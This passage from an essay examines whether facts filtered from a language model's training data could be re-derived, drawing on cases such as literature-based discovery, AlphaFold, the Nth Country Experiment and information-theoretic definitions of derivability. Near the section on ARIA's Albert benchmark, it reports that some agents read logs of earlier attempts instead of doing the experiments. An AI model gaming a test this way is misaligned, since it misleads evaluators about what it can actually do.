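The main limit of the method is the number of possible connections. The medical database that Arrowsmith searched held 8 million records in 1996, which makes about 32 trillion pairs of articles. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that most paths through such a network are scientifically meaningless, and Swanson and Smalheiser thought that recognising the useful ones took a high level of subject expertise. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated the fish-oil discovery in *Toward discovery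 support systems*, but they knew what they were looking for. This is a large advantage because a reasoner who knows the answer can tell which of the many candidates to keep.

In *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) used a program to search pre-2021 papers on the atmospheres of distant planets for pairs of claims that might conflict. The program found 161 candidate pairs. A human reviewer checked 16 of the highest-ranked and judged only one to be a real contradiction, in which two instruments gave very different wind speeds for the same planet.

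Mao then turned the best leads into ten questions and compared them with papers published from 2021 to 2026. Later researchers had answered two, partly addressed seven and left one open. But one of the ten questions reflects later knowledge. It asks whether observations by the James Webb Space Telescope have confirmed predictions from before its launch. Nobody would have put it that way in 2020, since the telescope launched in December 2021. Later knowledge easily gets into K when people or models from 2026 help to write the questions, so some researchers now train models only on old text.

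### A system that reads both literatures

A language model trained on most of the scientific literature already has something like both halves of Swanson's K, and with a search tool it can look up the details. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built a system called Robin to find new uses for existing drugs this way. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and chose one to work on, the failure of certain retinal cells to swallow and clear away waste. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and suggested 30 drugs that might help the cells do this.

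The researchers tested five of the 30, and one, Y-27632, helped. After analysing the results, Robin suggested more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a drug of the same type that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. A human analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 1.75-fold, but Robin's own analysis badly exaggerated the effect, putting the increase at 7.5-fold.

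Ghareeb and colleagues investigated why Robin had picked Y-27632 and found that one of the papers it retrieved had already shown the drug improving uptake in sluggish retinal cells from human donors. Other papers connected poor uptake with the disease. Robin's first success therefore had the same structure as Swanson's, with a single intermediate subject linking the drug to the disease. Running the search again without that paper would show how much the result depended on it. Robin might still have reached the drug from what biologists know about how drugs of this type affect cells, or it might have ranked the drug much lower.

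FutureHouse (2025) later reported a further test in human retinal stem cells. *Nature* published the work in May 2026 alongside a paper on Co-Scientist, a similar system from Google DeepMind, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the treatments proposed by both systems still need preclinical and clinical testing. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs for a type of leukaemia, and three of the five that researchers tested were active against it in the laboratory, according to AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026). A panel of 30 experts had first selected the most promising suggestions, so this is a result for Co-Scientist and the experts together, and we cannot infer p for the system alone from it.

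A model can have both premises and still fail to combine them well. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries of two papers and asked them to predict the main idea of a later paper that built on both. A judging model scored each prediction from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the real idea. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, which roughly means it got the topic right but missed the central contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well. The later papers came out after July 2023, so Gemini may even have seen some of them in training. However, a prediction that differs from the published idea isn't necessarily bad, because two papers can lead to many good ideas.

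He-Yueya and colleagues then trained the small model on about 10,000 examples of this task, all from research on language and computation. It scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro and also improved in fields it had not trained on. So K has to include both the facts and the reasoner's practice in combining them. Filtering out facts does not remove that practice.

### Levinthal's argument

In the fish-oil case the premises were in print and the inference was short. Working out a protein's shape from the laws of physics and its amino acid sequence takes an extremely long inference. Christian Anfinsen provided evidence that these premises are enough. Around 1960 he showed that an enzyme he had chemically unfolded would return to its working shape once he removed the chemicals, with only its own sequence and the water around it to determine how it folded.

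Proteins often fold in less than a second, and in 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out how strange this is. Suppose a protein has about 100 links, and each can take only three positions. The chain then has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At ten trillion shapes per second, it would take about 10²⁷ years to go through them all, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

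Levinthal concluded that proteins do not search at random. His argument rules out exhaustive search, for a molecule or for a computer, but it does not set a minimum amount of work for finding the shape. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated that if each wrong local arrangement is even slightly higher in energy than the correct one, the search time can fall from longer than the age of the universe to about what biologists observe. The chain can get individual links right and tend to keep them, so it does not have to find the whole shape at once.

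A computer can follow the same route by calculating the forces on every atom. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate twelve small proteins, none with more than 80 amino acids, which folded into roughly the shapes experimenters had measured. Simulating a millisecond takes around 400 billion steps, and a protein that needs a second to fold would take a thousand times as many. These simulations are about as close as anyone has come to deriving the shape of a protein from physical law, but they used formulas for the forces that chemists had partly adjusted to fit experiments.

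### What AlphaFold learned from other proteins

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure in minutes or hours on ordinary graphics processors, without simulating folding. Its second version, which DeepMind described in 2021, learned from the roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. For each new sequence, it also looks up related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across many species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. AlphaFold's accuracy fell substantially when it could find fewer than about 30 related sequences.

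AlphaFold does more than look up answers, though it may still be reusing other people's measurements rather than deriving structures. In the 2020 CASP competition, the organisers gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters had found but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, a level at which the remaining errors are often about as small as those of experiments. Its median was 87 on the hardest targets, for which no known structure offered a good template.

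A more direct test is to remove part of the training data. Gustaf Ahdritz, Mohammed AlQuraishi and colleagues built OpenFold, an open copy of the program, and retrained it on limited sets of proteins. In some runs they removed nearly all examples of one standard local structure, such as the helices or sheets that make up most proteins. OpenFold still predicted that structure surprisingly well. It seems to have learned something general about how chains pack together, which it could apply to arrangements almost absent from its training data.

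Other tests suggest that AlphaFold reuses structures from its training data. Some proteins can switch between two very different shapes, so physics has to allow both. Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues reported in 2024 that AlphaFold found both shapes for 35% of the switching proteins that were probably in its training data, but for only one of seven that were not, even though they generated about 280,000 predictions for those seven. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3, a later version that also predicts where small molecules attach to proteins. They altered the place where a molecule normally binds so that the molecule should no longer fit. The program often put it there anyway, which a reasoner working from the forces between atoms would not do.

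AlphaFold is probably performing a very good induction from measured cases, and has picked up some regularities of the physics along the way. This induction is reliable for proteins that resemble those it learned from in the relevant respects, even when no single one is a close match, but much less reliable for behaviour that was rare in its data. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one string from another, would reflect almost none of the gain from the archive of measured structures, because physics and the sequence already fix the shape and the archive only reduces the computation needed to find it.

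A filter on protein structures would have the same problem as the filter on Canberra. If a developer removed one protein's structure but kept the rest of the archive, AlphaFold could often recover the missing structure. If the developer removed the whole archive but kept every physics textbook, a reasoner would have to derive the structure from physics, which is much slower. Whether a fact is safe to leave in or worth taking out therefore depends on which related facts the developer keeps.

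### The Nth Country Experiment

Between 1964 and 1967, the laboratory at Livermore in California, one of the two American centres of nuclear weapons design, tested whether physicists without secret knowledge of weapons could design one using only public sources. It hired three who had recently finished their doctorates, and two of them, David Dobson and Robert Selden, stayed until the end. The work took about three person-years, and the laboratory judged the design credible.

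The name referred to the "Nth" country, the next that might try to obtain such a weapon. Dobson and Selden had no secret information, but their K included years of training in physics, access to good libraries, and two decades of published science that physicists in the early 1940s did not have. They also knew that the task was possible. A reasoner who knows this has grounds to keep trying and can rule out many of the reasons why an attempt might fail.

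The verdict leaves a good deal unproved. Nobody built or tested the design, so the experiment doesn't show whether a country or a group could have turned it into a working device. The laboratory chose a single team and had no comparison group of, say, engineers or students, so nobody can tell how much of the team's K was essential. When the physicists proposed tests, the laboratory's staff supplied the answers, but another country would have had to carry out the tests itself. The judges also had secret knowledge that Dobson and Selden lacked, and without the judges the two could not have been nearly so sure that they had succeeded. Outsiders cannot check the judgment either, because the government has released the report only with large parts removed.

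### Skill that text does not hold

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that work of this kind also needs tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and working beside others, and do not or cannot fully write down. The weapons designers they interviewed described a kind of judgment that newcomers took years to learn from experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also observed that countries that began later, sometimes with information from earlier programmes, still had to redo much of the work themselves. If they are right, a complete library would not contain everything that designers know, and some of that knowledge could disappear if people stopped practising it.

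Some of this evidence can be read another way. Later programmes may have been slow because they lacked money, materials or political support, and designers have an interest in believing that nobody can easily replace them. The Nth Country Experiment also seems to count against a strong version of the argument, since newcomers produced a credible design in a few years. But they produced it only on paper, and much of the skill MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is in judging whether a design can be trusted and in building it.

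Harry Collins found a cleaner example in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Published papers described how the laser worked, but Collins found no one who had built a working one from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone from a laboratory that already had one. Some of them still failed at first, because their informants did not always know which details mattered.

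For a language model, tacit knowledge is a gap in K that exists even without filtering. The gap is not necessarily permanent, since people's skill may leave traces in data even if nobody can state it. AlphaFold learned regularities from the Protein Data Bank that no biologist had written down as rules. Laser building left fewer such traces, because laboratories seldom published their failed attempts. A builder with no contacts could still have learned from his own attempts, but he would have been using E to make up for what was missing from K.

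## Which facts cannot be reached without observation or experiment?

A laser builder can learn things from failed attempts he could not learn by rereading the published papers, even with unlimited time, because thinking about data cannot add to the information the data contain about the world. Information theory has a short theorem to this effect.

### The data processing inequality

Someone who faces a yes-or-no question and thinks both answers equally likely is missing one bit of information. The mutual information of X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be a fact about the world, Y everything the reasoner has to go on (its background knowledge and its observations), and Z anything it works out from Y. Since Z depends on X only through Y,

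I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data processing inequality. It means that no calculation on a set of data can yield more information about the world than the data already contain. The inequality doesn't include B, so the limit applies to every reasoner, even Laplace's demon.

Suppose a cook has boiled water a thousand times in a kitchen at sea level where the air pressure never changes, and the thermometer has read 100 °C each time. Hypothesis A is that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. Hypothesis B is that it boils at a lower temperature wherever the air pressure is lower. Both predict all thousand readings with certainty. If the cook began by giving each a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

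(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 1 × ½) = ½

after the first reading, and still one half after the thousandth. The readings carry zero bits about which hypothesis is true, so anything the cook calculates from them also carries zero bits. A single reading at 3,000 metres, where water boils at about 90 °C, supplies the missing bit.

Philosophers call this underdetermination by data. Breaking the tie by preferring the simpler hypothesis would lead the cook to A, which is false. A cook whose K included a table of water's vapour pressure would not need to climb the mountain, because other people's measurements would already be part of Y. In a real kitchen, the weather changes the air pressure enough to move the boiling point by a degree or so, so a patient cook with a barometer and a good thermometer could settle the question at home. Whether a fact needs a new experiment therefore depends on which data the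 reasoner has and how precise they are.

The inequality sets an upper limit, and a reasoner may fall far short of it. Once Eric Lu had the number RSA-260, he had all the information about its factors and needed only computing to find them, whereas more computing would not help the cook.

### Seeing and doing

Sometimes no amount of observation can answer a question, and the reasoner has to change something and see what happens. Suppose a panel has a red lamp and a green lamp, which are both on half the time and both off the other half. The red lamp's circuit might switch the green one, the green lamp's circuit might switch the red one, or a hidden timer might switch both.

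| How the panel works | Chance that green is on when red happens to be on | Chance that green is on when an engineer forces red on |
|---|---|---|
| Red switches green | 1 | 1 |
| Green switches red | 1 | ½ |
| A timer switches both | 1 | ½ |

An engineer who only watches the two lamps will never learn which arrangement is real. Forcing the red lamp on a few times would show whether it switches the green one. If it doesn't, she can force the green lamp on to find out whether there is a timer.

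Confusing the two kinds of probability can reverse a conclusion. In an invented example from *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. Yet if every patient took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. This is because doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a symptom that only people naturally resistant to the disease develop, and it harms everyone else.

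The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three layers, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining. The first covers what tends to go with what, the second covers what would happen if someone intervened, and the third covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that complete knowledge of one layer is almost never enough to answer every question in the layer above, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost never" means that a causal system drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possibilities has zero probability of being an exception. They add that no amount of computing time, memory or data from the lower layer makes up for the missing information.

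Even experiments can fail to settle what would have happened under different conditions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) includes a model that amounts to a lamp with a switch and a hidden coin, which is tossed again each time. The lamp lights if the switch is up and the coin shows heads, or if the switch is down and the coin shows tails. Suppose a second lamp lights whenever the coin shows heads, regardless of the switch. Both lamps light half the time, whichever way an experimenter sets the switch. But if the switch had been the other way on a particular occasion, the first lamp would have done the opposite of what it did, while the second would have done the same. An experimenter who could see the coin would be able to tell the lamps apart.

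People can still learn causes by watching, as astronomers have done without experimenting on planets. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule this out in general, and much of their work concerns what people can infer from observations when they also know part of the causal structure. If the engineer already knows that there is no timer and that no wire leads out of the green lamp, watching is enough. But this extra knowledge has to come from K, and the data may not be able to confirm it. Ibeling and Icard prove that statistics cannot verify any assumption strong enough to let a reasoner infer counterfactuals in general from experimental results.

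A language model learns mostly from text and runs no experiments during that training, but it can still get beyond the bottom layer because the text includes reports of other people's experiments. A published drug trial, for example, adds the result of an intervention to K. If a filter removed every report of the trial, the model might be unable to work out the result, however many hospital records it had.

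### How many digits a forecast needs

Laplace gave his demon the exact position of everything at one instant. In a chaotic system, approximate positions are of limited use, because small errors grow exponentially. If the error today is δ, then after a time t it is roughly δ × 10^(t/τ), where τ is the time an error takes to grow tenfold. A forecast becomes worthless when the error reaches some size D, which happens at

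t = τ × log₁₀(D/δ).

Each extra correct digit in the first measurement therefore extends the forecast by the same length of time, τ.

In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, with errors growing about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes an error of 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the sun, in 100 million years. To forecast the Earth's position 200 million years ahead, astronomers would have to know its current position to within 1.5 nanometres, the width of several atoms. For 300 million years, they would have to know it to within about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton, a scale at which "the position of the Earth" hardly means anything. No existing measurement is that precise, and a faster computer cannot supply the missing precision.

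Weather may be even harder to predict. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest, so each additional digit of precision extends the forecast by less than the one before, and no finite precision would extend a detailed forecast much past two weeks. As with boiling water, less detailed questions are easier to answer. Nobody can tell whether it will rain in Canberra on a given afternoon next July, but we can safely predict that July there will be colder than January.

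### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a vastly better reasoner could learn a great deal from very little evidence. In the story, stars start to brighten and dim, one each second, in what proves to be a binary message. Over about a month and a half, the people of Earth receive 4,194,304 bits, which form a kind of picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. These people have an average IQ of 140 on our scale and spend the decades between pictures analysing them. After three pictures, they have a good theory of the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information his senses gave him. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though it might still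 prefer Newton's mechanics.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much a reasoner can learn from data. A reasoner cannot expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit with no correlation to a quantity carries no information about it. He thinks the limit is far above anything people achieve. If we only count bits, he seems to be right, because a physicist could write down the equations of general relativity in perhaps a few thousand bits, while a webcam frame of an apple can contain millions, though most of those describe the apple's colour.

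The apple's motion provides much less. Its height at time t is h + vt − ½at², where the starting height h, the starting velocity v and the acceleration a are all unknown. Three frames are just enough to solve for them, so a reasoner would need a fourth to test whether the acceleration is constant. The LessWrong post *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* reproduces a summary with a more modest claim, that one or two frames would be enough for principles on the order of Galileo's account of falling. One or two frames of a single apple's motion are too few even for that. Other objects in the picture, or the way grass bends, might help a little.

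titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the frames do not contain the necessary information. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, but a video of two falling apples shows them moving downward side by side, and not toward each other. For two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetical slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in the 1790s, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

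Webcam frames of a falling apple fit explanations other than Newton's law of gravitation. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To propose Newton's law, the reasoner has to suppose a mass out of shot, some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything it can see. General relativity is even harder to identify, because over a fall of five metres its predictions differ from Newton's by a few nanometres at most, and a webcam would record the same frames under either theory. Some reasoners might think general relativity the simpler theory, since its equations are short in the right mathematical language, but they would have had that preference before they saw the apple.

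I(X;Y) is therefore close to zero for the choice between Newton and Einstein, and titotal is right that three frames could not make general relativity probable. But Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be under consideration, and titotal concedes that the passage has this weaker reading. On that reading, the claim is probably true but not very impressive, because a reasoner with unlimited time could list every short mathematical theory, including general relativity, without seeing any frames.

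The spaceship example also supports Yudkowsky more than titotal allows. Einstein started from the thought that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration, so the fact that all objects fall at the same rate is a clue to general relativity. The clue helped Einstein because he already had special relativity and decades of experiments on light in his K. Researchers now try to imitate that starting point with models trained on old text. The dispute is partly about what the superintelligence knows before it looks at the apple, which the story leaves vague.

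People took much longer than three frames to decode a simulated alien message. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) describes an art project in which a spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted the message in May 2023. A community of 5,000 volunteers needed ten days to extract it from the raw radio data. After about a year, a father and daughter worked out that it showed five amino acids, with the advantage of sharing a planet and its chemistry with the artist who composed it.

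### Discovering the rules of invented worlds

A reasoner can also fail when the evidence is sufficient. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses by analysing Tycho Brahe's observations, without any experiment. Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, gave ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 simulated observations of a similar system, roughly ten times as precise as Tycho's. He removed the labels and said the data came from a "nanocircuit", so that the model could not just recall the answer. After 67 minutes it arrived at combinations of circles. When he told it that the answer involved ellipses, it checked and agreed that the data supported this well. This was one informal trial, and Panchekha suspects that he made the task too hard by not mentioning that the measurements were angles on a sphere.

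Knowing the real world's physics can be a handicap. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave three leading models 10 to 12 plain-language observations from worlds with different laws and asked them to infer the rules, restate them precisely and predict new cases. The models passed all the required stages in 6 of 15 trials in a world where force equals mass times velocity, 6 of 15 in a world with Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in the more elaborate Decay World. In Decay World they almost always predicted the right direction of change, but often got the size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When a model reviewed its own work, it missed the error in at least two thirds of the trials that contained one.

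Panchekha and Zhang chose what the models would see, but in ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) the models had to choose for themselves. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built a system called Albert and placed it in five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, and Albert has three to six instruments to investigate them. One language-model agent makes the first observations. Others then propose hypotheses, select one to test, run the experiment and, when the records grow too long, summarise them. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

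OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and there were some rules that none of the models ARIA tried found. But scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

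These scores are rather generous. ARIA runs each model three times in each world and keeps the best result, so a model that solves a world on half of its attempts has about an 88% chance of getting full marks for it. A scientist in a real laboratory has no one to tell her which of her three theories is best. ARIA also does not penalize false rules, so a model can gain by submitting extra guesses. Outsiders cannot check how hard the worlds are, because ARIA keeps them secret to stop them getting into training data.

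In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing the experiments. ARIA calls this smart behaviour that ruins the benchmark, and now isolates each run. The agents were replacing E with K, much as the cook could use a table instead of going up the mountain. A model with internet access may likewise look up a withheld fact, so anyone testing whether it can derive that fact has to watch for this.

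In Alloy, ARIA's other test, Albert has to make the best possible material from a set of 40 base compounds, and its score falls with every experiment it runs. Even ignoring proportions, there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) ways to choose the ingredients, so Albert can try only a tiny fraction of them. ARIA found surprisingly little benefit from letting the models write their own programs or keep notes on strategy from earlier runs. Some programs helped, but others led the agents to spend a long time debugging.

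### Simulators, robots and human helpers

Albert's simulators are unusual because their rules are the truth that Albert has to find. A simulator of the real world contains only what its builders knew or assumed. Running it can reveal consequences that nobody had worked out, which saves a great deal of B, but it provides no new evidence about whether the assumptions are right. The 2006 calculation that put water's boiling point at 77 °C would not have moved to 100 °C if the researchers had run it for another year, and they needed a measurement of the real boiling point to learn that it was wrong.

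An automated laboratory can make new measurements quickly. In 2025 Ju Li's group at MIT described a system called CRESt, in which AI models choose recipes for fuel-cell catalysts and robots make and test them. Over three months the group used it to explore more than 900 recipes and run 3,500 electrochemical tests, or nearly 40 a day. The best catalyst, a mixture of eight elements, delivered 9.3 times as much power density per dollar as pure palladium. The group had trouble reproducing results, so they added cameras and a model to spot errors such as a misplaced sample. The robots let the group run many more experiments, but only of the kinds their equipment could perform.

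Human helpers are slower and much more flexible. Robin, the drug-finding system, could not run experiments itself, so its E consisted of the researchers who tested its suggestions. Human helpers also bring their own K. They may notice that a sample looks wrong, correct a mistake in the instructions without saying so, or decline to test an idea they know will fail, and a later report may credit the whole result to the model. A model's E can also change even if the model doesn't, because someone who reads its suggestion may try the experiment and give it the result.

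## Can derivability be defined without naming a reasoner?

A filtering rule would be much easier to apply if derivability depended only on the fact and the text left in the corpus. Developers could check each fact once, and the answer would still hold if someone later built a stronger model or connected an old one to a laboratory. Logicians, computer scientists and information theorists have all proposed definitions that might meet this condition, and some of them don't mention a reasoner.

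### Logical consequence

A fact F is a logical consequence of a set of premises Γ, written Γ ⊨ F, if F is true in every possible situation in which all the premises are true. This definition doesn't refer to any reasoner's abilities. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that in first-order logic, the usual formal language of mathematics, every logical consequence has a finite proof. An ideal reasoner that wrote out all possible proofs would therefore eventually reach every consequence.

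The definition is most useful for showing that a claim does not follow. For example, the laws of physics do not entail that Australia's capital is Canberra, so no reasoner, however powerful, could deduce it from them.

It is much less useful when F does follow, because it again has the problem of logical omniscience and counts every theorem as known, including the factors of RSA-2048.

Γ also cannot simply be the training corpus, because a large corpus contradicts itself. For example, it may contain both the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the claim that it is not. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If Sydney is the capital, then "Sydney is the capital or Alexa Wilkins had soup for lunch" is true. If Sydney is also not the capital, the second half must be true, so she had soup. Every statement and its negation would therefore count as derivable.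 Someone would first have to select a consistent set of premises, and even then the definition would leave out the existence of Neptune and everything else that scientists reach by abduction.

### The shortest program

In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov and others proposed measuring the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The conditional form lets the program read another string first. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition, which amounts to

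K(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }.

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and U is a universal machine, which can run any program. K denotes Kolmogorov complexity, not background knowledge. If x is the fact and y is the retained text, we might call x derivable from y when K(x|y) is much smaller than the length of x.

This measure works well for separating systematic facts from arbitrary ones when the strings are very long. A program of a few thousand bits can print the first billion binary digits of π. A record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has no program that short, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by even ten bits.

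The definition mentions a machine, U, but for long strings the choice hardly matters. By the invariance theorem, any two universal machines U and W have a constant c such that

|K_U(x|y) − K_W(x|y)| ≤ c

for every x and y. To run a program written for W on U, a programmer can put an interpreter in front of it, which is a program that makes U imitate W. The constant is roughly the length of the interpreter, so it stays the same however long x is. An interpreter of 100,000 bits makes no real difference to a billion digits of π.

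It makes a great deal of difference to a short fact. Take 83, the smaller factor of 8,051. In the programming language Python, this program finds the smallest factor of a given number n:

```
i=2
while n%i:i+=1
print(i)
```

The program that uses n has 27 characters, counting line breaks, or 216 bits. The program print(83) has nine characters, or 72 bits, and doesn't use n. Judging by the lengths of these two programs, 8,051 is no help in finding 83, although anyone who can divide could find 83 from it in a few minutes.

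A programmer could also design a language in which the single bit 0 prints "Canberra" and every other program is a 1 followed by ordinary Python. "Canberra" takes 64 bits in ordinary text, but its complexity in this language is one bit, even without any evidence about Australia. The invariance theorem still holds because c is large enough to cover the difference, but it isn't useful for a fact whose whole content is smaller than c.

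Everyone could agree on one standard language, which would rule out such tricks, but the commands built into a language are a kind of background knowledge. In a language with a built-in factoring command, 8,051 would help more in finding 83 than it does in Python. Agreeing on a language is therefore a way of naming a reasoner, though a rather simple one. Another remedy is to ask about ten thousand factorisations at once, so that the 216 bits are a negligible part of the total. That gives a sensible answer about factoring in general, but not about 83.

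Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Suppose some program could calculate the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

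Gregory Chaitin drew a stronger conclusion in 1974. Every formal system of mathematics has a limit L, and nobody can prove within the system that a particular string has a complexity above L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. People can prove that a long string is simple by producing a short program for it, but beyond L they cannot prove that no such program exists. This is a problem for a filtering rule, because a developer who deletes a fact on the grounds that nobody could work it out wants proof that no short program produces it.

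### Charging for time

Given RSA-2048, the 27-character program would print a prime factor about 1,024 bits long, so the factor has a low conditional complexity and counts as derivable. The program would need about 10³⁰⁸ attempts. An obvious repair is to set a time limit t:

Kᵗ(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x within t steps }.

The version with a time limit is computable in principle, because one can run every program up to a certain length and stop each after t steps. If t is 10²⁰, trial division takes too long to factor RSA-2048, and no known program much shorter than the factor prints it in time. Leonid Levin suggested dropping the fixed limit and adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Trial division on RSA-2048 then counts as 216 bits for the program plus about 1,023 for the time, which is more bits than the factor has.

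Neither version solves the problem of short answers. Both still allow the unknown program that prints the correct verdict on the starting position in chess, because that program is fast as well as short.

Long answers can cause the same trouble. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose one stretches a secret 256-bit seed into a billion bits. The generator with the seed written into it is a short, fast program for the string, so the string's time-bounded complexity is tiny. But if the generator is secure, nobody without the seed can predict the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. (Cryptographers generally assume that secure generators exist, though this is unproved.) A low time-bounded complexity therefore shows that a quick derivation exists, but not that anyone could find it.

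The choice of machine also matters more once running time counts. Reasonable designs of ordinary computer can imitate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so t steps on one might take t² on another. A laptop running a billion steps a second would finish 10⁹ steps in one second but take about 32 years to finish 10¹⁸. Complexity theorists ignore such differences. Their class P contains every problem that has an efficient method, in a broad sense of "efficient" that treats t steps and t² alike. Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2026) explain in *Computational relative entropy* that this lets researchers freely convert one problem into another and treat a huge range of problems as equivalent.

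Membership in a class like P doesn't depend on which ordinary machine is used, but the members are problems with infinitely many cases. Nobody knows whether factoring is in P, though factoring RSA-2048 alone certainly is, because there exists a program that has the two primes written into it and prints them. The same holds for any finite list of questions, and every fact that a developer might want to filter is on some finite list. Meyer and colleagues mention earlier work in which the observer has a fixed number of operations, but consider it too fine-grained to show the general structure of the theory. For one model and one fact, however, the budget has to be a fixed number of operations on a particular machine.

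### Information that a reader can use

The remaining definitions put the observer into the formula. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a set V of predictors. Each predictor looks at some evidence X, or at nothing, and gives probabilities for the possible values of Y, the thing to be predicted. V might contain all linear formulas, or all neural networks of a certain size. A predictor's surprise at an answer is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that answer. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any member of V can achieve with the evidence, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can achieve without it. The usable information in X about Y is the difference:

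I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear formulas with errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to R², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a message encrypted by RSA with a public key. Suppose the messages are restaurant reviews, half of them favourable, and Y is whether a review is favourable. V contains programs that can judge the tone of English text but cannot break RSA. Without any evidence, they can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for a surprise of 1 bit. They do no better with the encrypted review, so it contains almost no usable information. With the plain text, a program that always gives the right answer a probability of 95% has a surprise of about 0.07 bits, so the plain text contains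 about 0.93 bits of usable information.

In Shannon's theory, the encrypted review and the plain text contain the same information about Y, because the encrypted review and the public key together determine the plain text. Decrypting the review therefore adds no information, as the data processing inequality requires. But computation can create usable information. Decryption raises it from about 0 to 0.93 bits, because someone else has done the part of the calculation that the programs in V could not do.

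Suppose the reviewer had used RSA-260 as the key. Until September 2026, the encrypted reviews would have been useless to almost everybody. Once Eric Lu's two primes were public, anyone with a laptop could have decrypted the reviews. The encrypted text would not have changed, and an ideal reasoner could have learned just as much from it before the primes were public.

Computation cannot create usable information from evidence that has no connection with Y. Xu and colleagues prove that if X and Y are independent, the usable information is zero for every V, so a better computer would not have helped the cook at sea level. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) argue in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that running a physics simulation can turn hidden structure into a form that a limited learner can use, but that no model, however large, can recover what a detector never recorded.

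### Adding background knowledge, and looking at one fact

A reader usually knows something already. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the measure to usable information beyond a baseline. With C for the baseline, it is

I_V(X→Y | C) = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C, X).

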